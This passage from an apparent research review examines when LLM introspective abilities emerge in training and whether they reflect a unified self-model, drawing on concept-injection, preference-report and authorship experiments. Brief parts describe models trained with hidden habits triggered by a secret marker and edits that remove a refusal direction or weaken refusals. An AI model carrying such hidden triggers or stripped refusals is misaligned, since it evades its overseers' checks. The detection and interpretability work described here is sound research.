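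| Whether the researcher injected a concept | DPO | Macar and colleagues |

On the two-sentence task, accuracy stayed near chance for most of pretraining and rose only in the last checkpoints. Much earlier checkpoints could already answer simple questions about the sentences, so the delay wasn't just due to learning to choose between two options. Choosing between sentences doesn't require the model to decide when to say "yes", which may be why this ability appears earlier than detection.

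But the studies used different disturbances at different layers and strengths, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the question asked. One fair comparison would use the same injections at every checkpoint and ask both whether there was an injection and where it was.

### Signals that fade before the answer

A model can also answer "no" when asked about an injection that left a clear trace in its middle layers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied this in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. They injected a concept vector into layers 21 to 42 while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the vector and asked the model about the injection. Any effect on the answer had to come from what the model had stored about the earlier text.

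With a plain question, the probability of "yes" rose only from 0.2% without an injection to 0.3% with one. The team then used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer. A difference between injected and ordinary trials appeared at about layer 48 and was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" under injection was close to 100%. That probability then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

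Training shapes only the last layer to work with the output step, so a 100% probability of "yes" at layer 60 doesn't mean that the model was about to say "yes". The difference between the two kinds of trial is better evidence, since it shows that the injection affected the layers in a way that favours "yes".

With prompting, much of the signal appeared in the model's answer. When the prompt included a document on how transformers could access their earlier states, the chance of a "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one. Answers to unrelated questions hardly changed when the correct answer was obvious. But answers to questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 26 points under some prompts, so part of the effect may be a general response to uncertainty.

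The model didn't need an accurate description of the experiment. With the same document, it did better when the prompt falsely said that the researchers had retrained its weights (84% accuracy) than when it correctly described an injection (70%). Accuracy also reached 84% when the prompt asked only whether some concept seemed salient and included meaningless filler. The salience result is easier to explain, because the injected concept is more active, and a model could answer correctly without representing that anyone had changed its activations.

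Prompts don't carry over well between models either. The document on introspection lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38% but helped Qwen2.5-72B. The signal faded in the final layers of all three models.

The team also tested whether the layers contained the identity of the concept by asking the model to pick it from a numbered list of nine. They measured the mutual information between the concept and the model's choice, which ranges from zero if the choice reveals nothing to log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, if it always reveals the concept. The best prompt gave 1.66 bits. Under that prompt, the model's choices at layer 62 were right 99.9% of the time for programming but never for cats or bread. Mutual information was highest where detection was at chance, so information about a concept can be present without the model detecting the injection.

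The fading resembles the effect of Gemma's late features that make "No" more likely, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues didn't compare training stages or check whether the same mechanism causes the fading. They suggest that post-training may discourage such claims, that pretraining text may make them seem unlikely, or that the model may simply answer "no" to unusual questions.

In other tasks too, the information inside a model can change separately from the model's use of it in answers. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through RL on code. Over 2,400 steps, the model's accuracy on a recall task fell from 59% to 51%, while a probe of its activations showed no clear trend. A decline in a model's reports is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the underlying information.

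### Learning to choose before learning to explain the choice

All these tests add something artificial to a model's activations. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau instead asked when a model can describe a decision rule it has learned from examples. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to make choices on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa, who is buying a washing machine.

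Each character has a hidden weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes. An option *x* has the value

$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i\,\frac{x_i - \min_i}{\max_i - \min_i}$$

where *p*ᵢ is the weight of attribute *i*, and the fraction places the option between the lowest and highest possible values of that attribute. Suppose Samsa's weights are −100 for noise and −50 for price, and two machines are otherwise equal. One is 20% of the way up the noise range and 80% of the way up the price range, so these attributes contribute −20 − 40 = −60. The other is at 60% and 10%, for −60 − 5 = −65. Samsa should choose the first. The model sees only the two machines and the correct choice, never the weights. Because the weights are random, common sense about washing machines can't reveal them.

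The researchers compared three sets of weights for each character: the true ones (*p*), the ones that best explain the model's choices (*p̂*), and the ones the model reports when asked how heavily it weighted each attribute (*p̃*). They asked for the report in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't look back at its choices. This gives two measures:

$$\text{decision performance} = \operatorname{corr}(\hat p,\,p), \qquad \text{faithfulness} = \operatorname{corr}(\hat p,\,\tilde p)$$

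Decision performance measures whether the model chooses as the character should, while faithfulness measures whether its report matches how it actually chooses, even if it chooses badly. Neither depends on the overall level of the weights. For example, if a model's choices imply weights of −40, −20, 0, 20 and 40, and it reports 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, its faithfulness is a perfect 1, even though two of the reported weights have the wrong sign.

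| Training step | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model chose well by step 1,000, after about 32,000 examples, but its reports were still poor. By step 3,000 the reports were accurate, although nobody had trained it to report anything. The delay resembles grokking, except that here the learning carries over from one task to another.

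In a comparison of model sizes, most models already had some faithfulness before training, probably because the same common sense shaped both their choices and their reports. Training on random weights broke this agreement. All sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters learned to choose well, but only the largest began to regain its earlier faithfulness. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended with negative faithfulness, which the team can't explain.

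### Where the preferences are stored

Atkinson and colleagues fine-tuned the model with LoRA, so they could remove the learned changes from some layers and leave the rest. When they did this one layer after another, choices and reports responded 5 or 6 layers earlier in the step-3,000 model than in the step-1,000 model. They suspect that the model already has machinery for putting information into words, and that the preferences must be stored in early enough layers for this machinery to use them.

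They tested this on Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers and does not report faithfully when all of them are trained. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers and froze the others, its reports became much more faithful. This might have happened because there were fewer parameters to train, so they also tried training only later layers, and faithfulness was then about zero or negative. This is the strongest evidence that the location matters, because the researchers changed it directly instead of comparing two checkpoints that may differ in many ways. It doesn't explain why the preferences move earlier in the 32-billion-parameter model, where no layers were frozen.

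If a report draws on the same information as the decision, the same parts of the network should matter for both. The team trained small extra adapters for new characters, one on top of the step-1,000 model and one on top of the step-3,000 model, and kept 32 pairs in which both members chose well but only the later one reported faithfully. They then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the decision and to the report. With these contributions in two long lists, *a* and *b*, the *attribution similarity* is

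$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

This measure of overlap is 1 if every part matters in the same proportion for both tasks and 0 if there is no overlap of this kind. It averaged 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones. Reports relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Decisions also relied most on layer 38 in the faithful models, but on layer 49 in the unfaithful ones.

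The team checked this by switching on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task, then testing it on the other task. Faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of their full effect.

But all the faithful adapters in this comparison are on the later checkpoint and all the unfaithful ones are on the earlier checkpoint, so the difference in similarity could come from other effects of longer training. Comparing the 100 characters within the step-1,000 model avoids this problem. Characters with more similar attributions had more faithful reports, but the correlation was only 0.20 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.38), which leaves about 96% of the variation in faithfulness unexplained.

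The measure is also unreliable for classifying a single model. The similarities have a standard deviation of 0.26 in the faithful group and 0.10 in the unfaithful group. If both were normally distributed, a cutoff at 0.2 would misclassify about 30% of the faithful models and about 12% of the unfaithful ones.

### How general the delay is

The delay doesn't appear in every model. When Atkinson and colleagues repeated the training with Gemma 4 31B, faithfulness either rose together with decision performance or stayed low. A faithful Gemma adapter still stored the preferences in relatively early layers, so the link between where preferences are stored and faithful reporting may hold across more models than the delay does.

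Even in Qwen3-32B, the delay depends on how the model answers. When it could reason in writing first, its reports stayed comparatively faithful throughout training, without the early collapse. The earlier checkpoints evidently had usable information about the preferences but couldn't report it directly. This looks more like late access than late learning, the same distinction used for fine-tuning and prompts. Written reasoning might also let the model work out the weights indirectly, from choices it imagines making. The result comes from a single run.

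These are self-reports only in a weak sense. The preferences belong to Gregor Samsa or Prometheus, and the prompt asks the model to imagine being that character, so an accurate report could simply state what the model has learned about someone else. The experiment shows that a model can describe a rule it follows without being trained on such descriptions, but not that it represents the rule as its own.

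*Me, Myself, and π* includes a simpler case, in which a model predicts its own output. Naphade and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to use arbitrary words as the first or second word of its answers to certain questions. The model then became better at predicting its own first or second word, without practice on such predictions. However, the researchers restricted its output to the 50 words used in training, so it could have succeeded just by repeating the word it had learned to associate with a question.

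Training a model to report can remove much of the delay. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) gave versions of Qwen3-14B hidden habits, such as answering in French after a secret marker. They trained an adapter that keeps the model's internal representation of the habit active while the model answers general questions about itself. With the adapter, the models gave some correct reports of all seven habits, and the reports tracked the model's acquisition of the habit. This fits the idea that the representation exists early and lacks only a connection to the report. But because the adapter supplies that connection, the result can't show when the connection would have formed on its own.

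*Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains one adapter on many models with known habits and applies it to new models. As with concept injection, adding DPO after SFT improved the reports, and the paper interprets the adapter as bringing out an ability the models already had. But new models with the adapter also often report habits from its training set that they don't have. Singh and colleagues also note that fine-tuning may install an ability instead of revealing one. When a report appears only after this kind of training, its timing may therefore reflect when the training happened, not when the model first had the information.

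## What emergence at different times implies for claims of a self-model

Olmo learned to locate an injection during pretraining but clearly succeeded at reporting one only after DPO. Someone could take such gaps in timing as evidence against a single self-model, as a sign that the self-model came first and its uses followed, or as a reason to drop the idea of a self-model. Researchers have mostly argued about self-models using evidence about layers or transfer between tasks, rather than when capabilities emerge, so the three arguments below are reconstructions except where a source is cited.

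What the emergence dates could show depends on how introspection and self-models are defined. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey quotes the philosophers Kammerer and Frankish, who define introspection as a process by which a system represents its own current mental states so that it can use the information to control its behaviour. A model with ten unrelated processes of this kind would meet that definition. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) require far more. They argue that sustained self-improvement may require a system to form, access and use a sufficiently complete description of itself, and conclude that current models have only "quasi-introspection". The claim of a unified self-model falls between these two positions because it requires a single representation that serves many tasks, but that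 representation need not be complete.

### Would one self-model make abilities emerge together?

The argument against a self-model runs as follows:

1. If one self-model served many self-related tasks, a model would become able to do all of them at about the same time.
2. Models become able to do them at different times.
3. So no single self-model serves them.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but premise 1 is false as stated, because every task requires more than information about the model. Suppose one self-model supplies the right information 90% of the time on every task. If the model then uses this information correctly 95% of the time on one task and 50% on another, and the errors are independent, it scores about 86% and 45%. With a threshold of 80%, only the first ability has emerged, though the self-model is equally good on both tasks.

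The format of the test can also create a gap. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the Delegate Game, found that eight of 11 models gained accuracy on multiple-choice science questions by choosing when to answer and when to delegate. Only two did so on factual questions that they had to answer in their own words. Most models seemed able to judge their confidence in their reasoning but not in their memory.

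The researchers then rewrote the science questions as short-answer questions and the factual ones as multiple choice. The advantage mostly moved with the format. Some of the remaining gap came from habits, such as GPT-4o answering too often and Claude 3 Haiku delegating too often. So they also measured how well each decision matched the model's earlier success on the same question:

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(a+c)(b+d)(c+d)}}$$

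Here *a* is the number of questions the model answered and had earlier got right, *b* the number it answered and had got wrong, *c* the number it delegated and had got right, and *d* the number it delegated and had got wrong. On this measure, the differences between the question sets shrank, and most models beat chance on each of the four sets, though none scored above 0.32.

The measure also partly depends on a model's habits, such as how cautious it is. Suppose a model can answer 50 of 100 questions correctly but is so cautious that it answers only 10, all correctly. Then *a* is 10, *b* is 0, *c* is 40 and *d* is 50, so the score is only 0.33.

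Elicitation can matter even more. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma 3 27B's activations associated with refusals. Detection of injected concepts rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false claims rose from 0% to 7.3%. With a 50% threshold, only the edited model would count as having the ability, although the edit didn't train it to detect anything. Lindsey likewise found that some older Claude models did better in versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals.

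*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that a model can seem to know its own limits by giving low confidence to any question that looks difficult, even if it has no access to its internal states. The ability to do a task that allows such a shortcut will tend to emerge earlier than the ability to do one that requires real self-knowledge.

The order in which these abilities emerge is also unsettled. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), limited work suggests that models acquire the ability to describe a learned behaviour early in training. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, by contrast, Qwen3-32B followed its hidden preferences well long before it could describe them.

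The argument would work if its first premise were narrowed to the claim that one self-model makes abilities emerge together when the tasks are otherwise equally hard, are scored comparably, allow the same shortcuts, and leave the model equally likely to decline to answer. The comparisons of training stages in the previous section don't meet these conditions.

### Could a self-model form before the model can use it?

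A defender of the self-model can argue from the same dates:

1. A model can form a representation of itself before it can use that representation in its answers.
2. Different tasks can gain access to the representation at different times.
3. So abilities that emerge at different times may still depend on one self-model.

The closest evidence from training for premise 1 comes from Atkinson and colleagues, who found a delay in Qwen3-32B's reports of preferences. However, those preferences belonged to fictitious characters, and Gemma showed no such delay.

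In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether a model represents which messages are its own and whether it uses that representation. They presented the same text as the model's own message, a user's message, or a system message (the developer's instructions). They checked whether the model's activations differed between its own message and the other two, a difference they call the *self-index*. They then asked the model who had written the message.

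Of 25 open models, 13 had the self-index, and seven of those 13 also recognised their own messages. None of the 12 models without the index did. If the two properties were unrelated, the chance that all seven would fall among the 13 is

$$\binom{13}{7}\Big/\binom{25}{7} = \frac{1{,}716}{480{,}700} \approx 0.004$$

The calculation somewhat overstates the evidence because it treats the seven models as independent, although two are Qwen3.8 models and two are from OpenAI's gpt-oss family. It also compares fully trained models, so it doesn't show when capabilities emerged during training. But the pattern is what one would expect if a representation has to exist before a model can use it.

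The argument shows only that staggered dates are compatible with a self-model. Counting them as evidence *for* one would be a mistake. Suppose the self-model forms at time *T*, and task *i* gains access to it after a delay *d*ᵢ:

$$t_i = T + d_i, \qquad d_i \ge 0$$

If three abilities emerge at 100, 250 and 700 billion tokens, a defender can put *T* at 50 billion and choose delays of 50, 200 and 650 billion. If all three emerge at 400 billion, the defender can keep the same *T* and set every delay to 350 billion. Because the delays can take any value, the claim fits every possible set of emergence times and so predicts none of them.

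To make the claim testable, researchers would have to measure *T* separately, and a probe alone isn't enough. Rubin and colleagues tested untrained networks, which can't have formed a self-model, and a probe could still locate an injection better than chance 256 tokens after the list of sentences, with no question in the prompt. A better measurement would also test whether the model uses the representation, for example by changing it and checking whether the answers change.

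### Does "self-model" add anything?

A third argument avoids the question of when a self-model forms:

1. Models learn self-related tasks one by one, as they learn translation or arithmetic.
2. These separate skills account for all of a model's success on the tasks.
3. So the idea of a self-model adds nothing to the explanation.

Some apparent self-reports don't depend on a self-model. Lindsey points out that a model stimulated to say "love" could correctly answer "I am thinking about love" without representing that it had such a thought.

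Lindsey also comes closest to making the deflationary argument in print, since he thinks several narrow circuits are the simplest explanation of his results. He allows that a model could have a global representation of its own "thoughts" but says his experiments provide no evidence of one. However, he argues from evidence about layers rather than about when capabilities emerge, and he doesn't claim that the concept of a self-model is useless.

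Similar evidence can lead to different conclusions. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade and colleagues infer from the lack of easy transfer across models and tasks that introspection is a distinct capability. A deflationist could cite weak transfer between self-related tasks as evidence of separate skills.

Concept injection is a problem for Premise 1. As Lindsey observes, models never encounter injected concepts during training, so they can't have learned to detect them the way they learn translation. The mechanism must have developed for another purpose. A deflationist can reply that this purpose was also narrow, such as checking whether a word fits its context, but then the skills are not as separate as the argument requires.

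Another difficulty is that learning to do something sometimes brings the ability to describe it. Atkinson and colleagues trained only the choices, yet accurate reports followed. Lindsey also cites Wang and colleagues (2025), who made a model risk-seeking by training a single vector that they added to its activations, and found that the model could still describe itself as risk-seeking. Separate skills could produce this only if describing a choice uses information stored by the skill of choosing. The two skills would then share some structure, though it need not extend to other self-related tasks.

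Li and colleagues' experiments are even harder for a deflationist to explain. In each layer, they found the eight directions along which a model's own message differed most from the same text presented as a user's message. They then replaced the values along these directions in the model's own message with those from the user's version. After this edit, the model claimed to have written the message at most 7% of the time in all seven configurations they tested (six models, one of them with and without written reasoning). The reverse edit made models more likely to claim they had written a user's message, though the size of the increase varied widely among them.

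The same edits affected a guessing game that never asks who wrote a message. In the game, a message says that its writer has chosen the secret number. The model should invite the user to guess if the model wrote the message, and should guess if the user did. The game gave usable results in nine combinations of configuration and instructions. In each, at least one edit changed the model's role in the predicted direction, and none changed it in the opposite direction. Every configuration still correctly answered at least 93% of questions about the message's content and about arithmetic.

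Removing the self-index changed the rate of claims by at least 17 points, but editing eight random directions changed it by up to 15. The text in the "model's own" message also need not have come from the model, so the index marks a role in the conversation rather than a memory of having written something. Both tasks also depend on who wrote the message. The experiments therefore support a shared representation of authorship, but provide little evidence about whether confidence, self-prediction and concept detection share it too.

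### How much each result should change your mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to compare evidence from dates with evidence from interventions:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{shared self-model})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{separate skills})}$$

The numbers below are invented. Suppose the probability that self-related abilities emerge at different times is 0.90 if there is a shared self-model and 0.95 if there are only separate skills. The first number is high because tasks differ in many other ways. Suppose also that the probability that editing one component impairs many self-related tasks is 0.8 under a shared self-model and 0.1 under separate skills.

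| Result | If shared | If separate | Belief in a shared self-model, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates are staggered | 0.90 | 0.95 | 48.6% | 9.5% |
| Dates coincide | 0.10 | 0.05 | 66.7% | 18.2% |
| One edit impairs many tasks | 0.80 | 0.10 | 88.9% | 47.1% |
| One edit doesn't impair many tasks | 0.20 | 0.90 | 18.2% | 2.4% |

Finding that capabilities emerge at different times barely changes the odds that a model has a self-model, multiplying them by about 0.95. A successful intervention multiplies the odds by eight, so it would take about 38 independent findings of different emergence times to offset one successful intervention.

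The eightfold figure depends on the edit being selective. An edit that damages the model in general will impair self-related tasks whether or not they share an underlying skill. If that raised the probability of the observed impairment under separate skills from 0.1 to 0.7, the same result would multiply the odds by only 1.14. In Li and colleagues' experiments, questions about arithmetic and content were unaffected, which is evidence that the edit was selective. Even so, their result should raise the odds of a unified self-model by much less than a factor of eight, because a single skill of tracking who wrote what would also explain it.

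### Better tests

#### Matched tasks

For each self-related task, researchers could build a control task with the same question about someone else. For example, a model asked to predict its own answer would also be asked to predict another model's answer from comparable information. Ackerman's text game similarly compared what a player knows with what its teammate knows.

Let *c*ᵢ be the date when control *i* emerges. If the control needs everything that the self-related version needs except the self-model, and the self-model becomes usable for every task at time *T*, then

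$$t_i = \max(T,\, c_i)$$

Suppose four controls emerge at 100, 200, 300 and 900 billion tokens and the self-model forms at 500 billion. The four self-related tasks should then emerge at 500, 500, 500 and 900 billion. If the tasks relied on separate skills instead, three of the dates would have no reason to coincide. Someone could still defend the self-model claim against dates that don't fit by assuming delays, but those delays would need a cause that doesn't affect the controls.

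#### Shared timing across seeds

Repeated training runs can test for a self-model even if each task has its own delay. Suppose the self-model forms at a different time *T*ᵣ in each run *r*, and the date for task *i* is

$$t_{ir} = T_r + d_i + e_{ir}$$

where *d*ᵢ is the task's usual delay and *e*ᵢᵣ is luck. The delay is the same in every run, so it has no effect on the correlation between two tasks across runs. If *T*ᵣ has a standard deviation of *σ*_T, and luck has a standard deviation of *σ*ₑ and is independent between tasks, that correlation is

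$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

With standard deviations of 15 and 10 billion tokens, the correlation is 0.69. If a model learns to judge its confidence earlier in one run than in others, it should then also tend to learn to predict its answers earlier in that run, even if self-prediction always comes much later. If the skills are fully separate, the correlation should be close to zero.

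Some runs learn everything faster, which would also make the emergence times correlate, so researchers should first subtract the emergence times of the matched controls. They would need more than about ten runs to detect a weak or moderate correlation.

The models from the repeated Pythia runs are probably too small for most self-related tasks, so repeating post-training would be more practical. Macar and colleagues produced concept detection in Olmo with LoRA and only 5,000 preference pairs. Researchers could repeat that training with many seeds and test several abilities during each run. This would show only whether the abilities emerge at the same time within that stage, since every run would start from the same pretrained model.

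#### Transfer after training one ability

If many tasks use one self-model, improving it through one task should help with the others. According to *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Perez and Long suggested in 2023 that training a model to answer accurately about its own capabilities and internal processes might produce a general capacity for introspection. They hoped this capacity would extend to questions such as whether the model is conscious.

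A fair test would train one copy of a model on a self-related task, such as predicting its own answers, and another copy on predicting a different model's answers. Both copies would then take tests of confidence and concept detection. If the copy trained on itself gains 20 points on concept detection and the other gains 15, only the 5-point difference could reflect improved self-knowledge. The other 15 points could come from practice with the format or with prediction in general.

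Training can also change how willing a model is to answer. Macar and colleagues cite a study by Rivera and Africa (2026), who fine-tuned models to detect vectors added to their activations. The best model detected them 95.5% of the time, but the training also weakened refusals. After such training, a model might therefore score higher on another self-report test because it denies fewer inner states. The tests should include tasks like the Delegate Game, where the model acts on self-knowledge without describing itself.

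A failure to transfer would be less informative than a success, because practice may improve how well the model uses its self-model on one task without improving the self-model itself.

#### Common causal components

The most direct test is to disable the components that one self-related task depends on and measure how performance changes on the others. Atkinson's team and Li's have both run versions of this test on two closely related tasks. To test the unified claim, researchers could select the components using confidence judgements alone, disable them, and then measure self-prediction, descriptions of learned behaviour and concept detection. Performance on the matched controls should stay intact. If it drops, the components might just be ones the model needs to process the question.

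A negative result would need careful interpretation. Atkinson and colleagues found that some models reported faithfully even though their choices and reports had little measured overlap. They suggest such a model might be a "correct confabulator", which gives accurate reports by a route unconnected to its decisions. A model could also have a shared self-model and separate routes that take over when someone disables the self-model.

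Repeating the edit at successive checkpoints would relate the test's results to when each ability emerges. If the argument about delayed access is right, a component that supports an early ability should also become necessary for abilities that emerge later. If each new ability instead depends on new components, the self-model does not help explain these abilities, whatever order they emerge in.

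### When abilities emerge together

Abilities that emerge together do not prove that a model has one self-model. Developers usually release only a few checkpoints from post-training, so abilities that emerge at different points between two checkpoints appear to emerge together. If four unrelated abilities each have an independent 80% chance of emerging during DPO, all four will emerge in that stage about 41% of the time. Checkpoints from within the stage could show whether they emerged at the same point.

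DPO could also improve several abilities for reasons unrelated to a self-model, such as better instruction following or more coherent answers. In that case, performance on matched questions about other people or models should improve at the same time.

A change in willingness is even harder to tell apart from a new self-model. If a model can already do four self-related tasks but answers every question about itself by saying that an AI has no inner states, training that removes this habit will make all four abilities seem to emerge at once. Macar and colleagues saw something like this with one ability, detecting injected concepts. Correct detection rose substantially when they fine-tuned models to prefer answers that affirm having thoughts and internal states. Removing the refusal direction also raised detection in four models besides Gemma 3 27B.

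Counting false claims doesn't always prevent this mistake. In Gemma, removing the refusal direction widened the gap between correct and false claims from 10.8 to 56.5 points. Someone comparing the two versions without knowing about the edit could easily conclude that the edited one had developed a self-model, although the only deliberate change was to its refusals.
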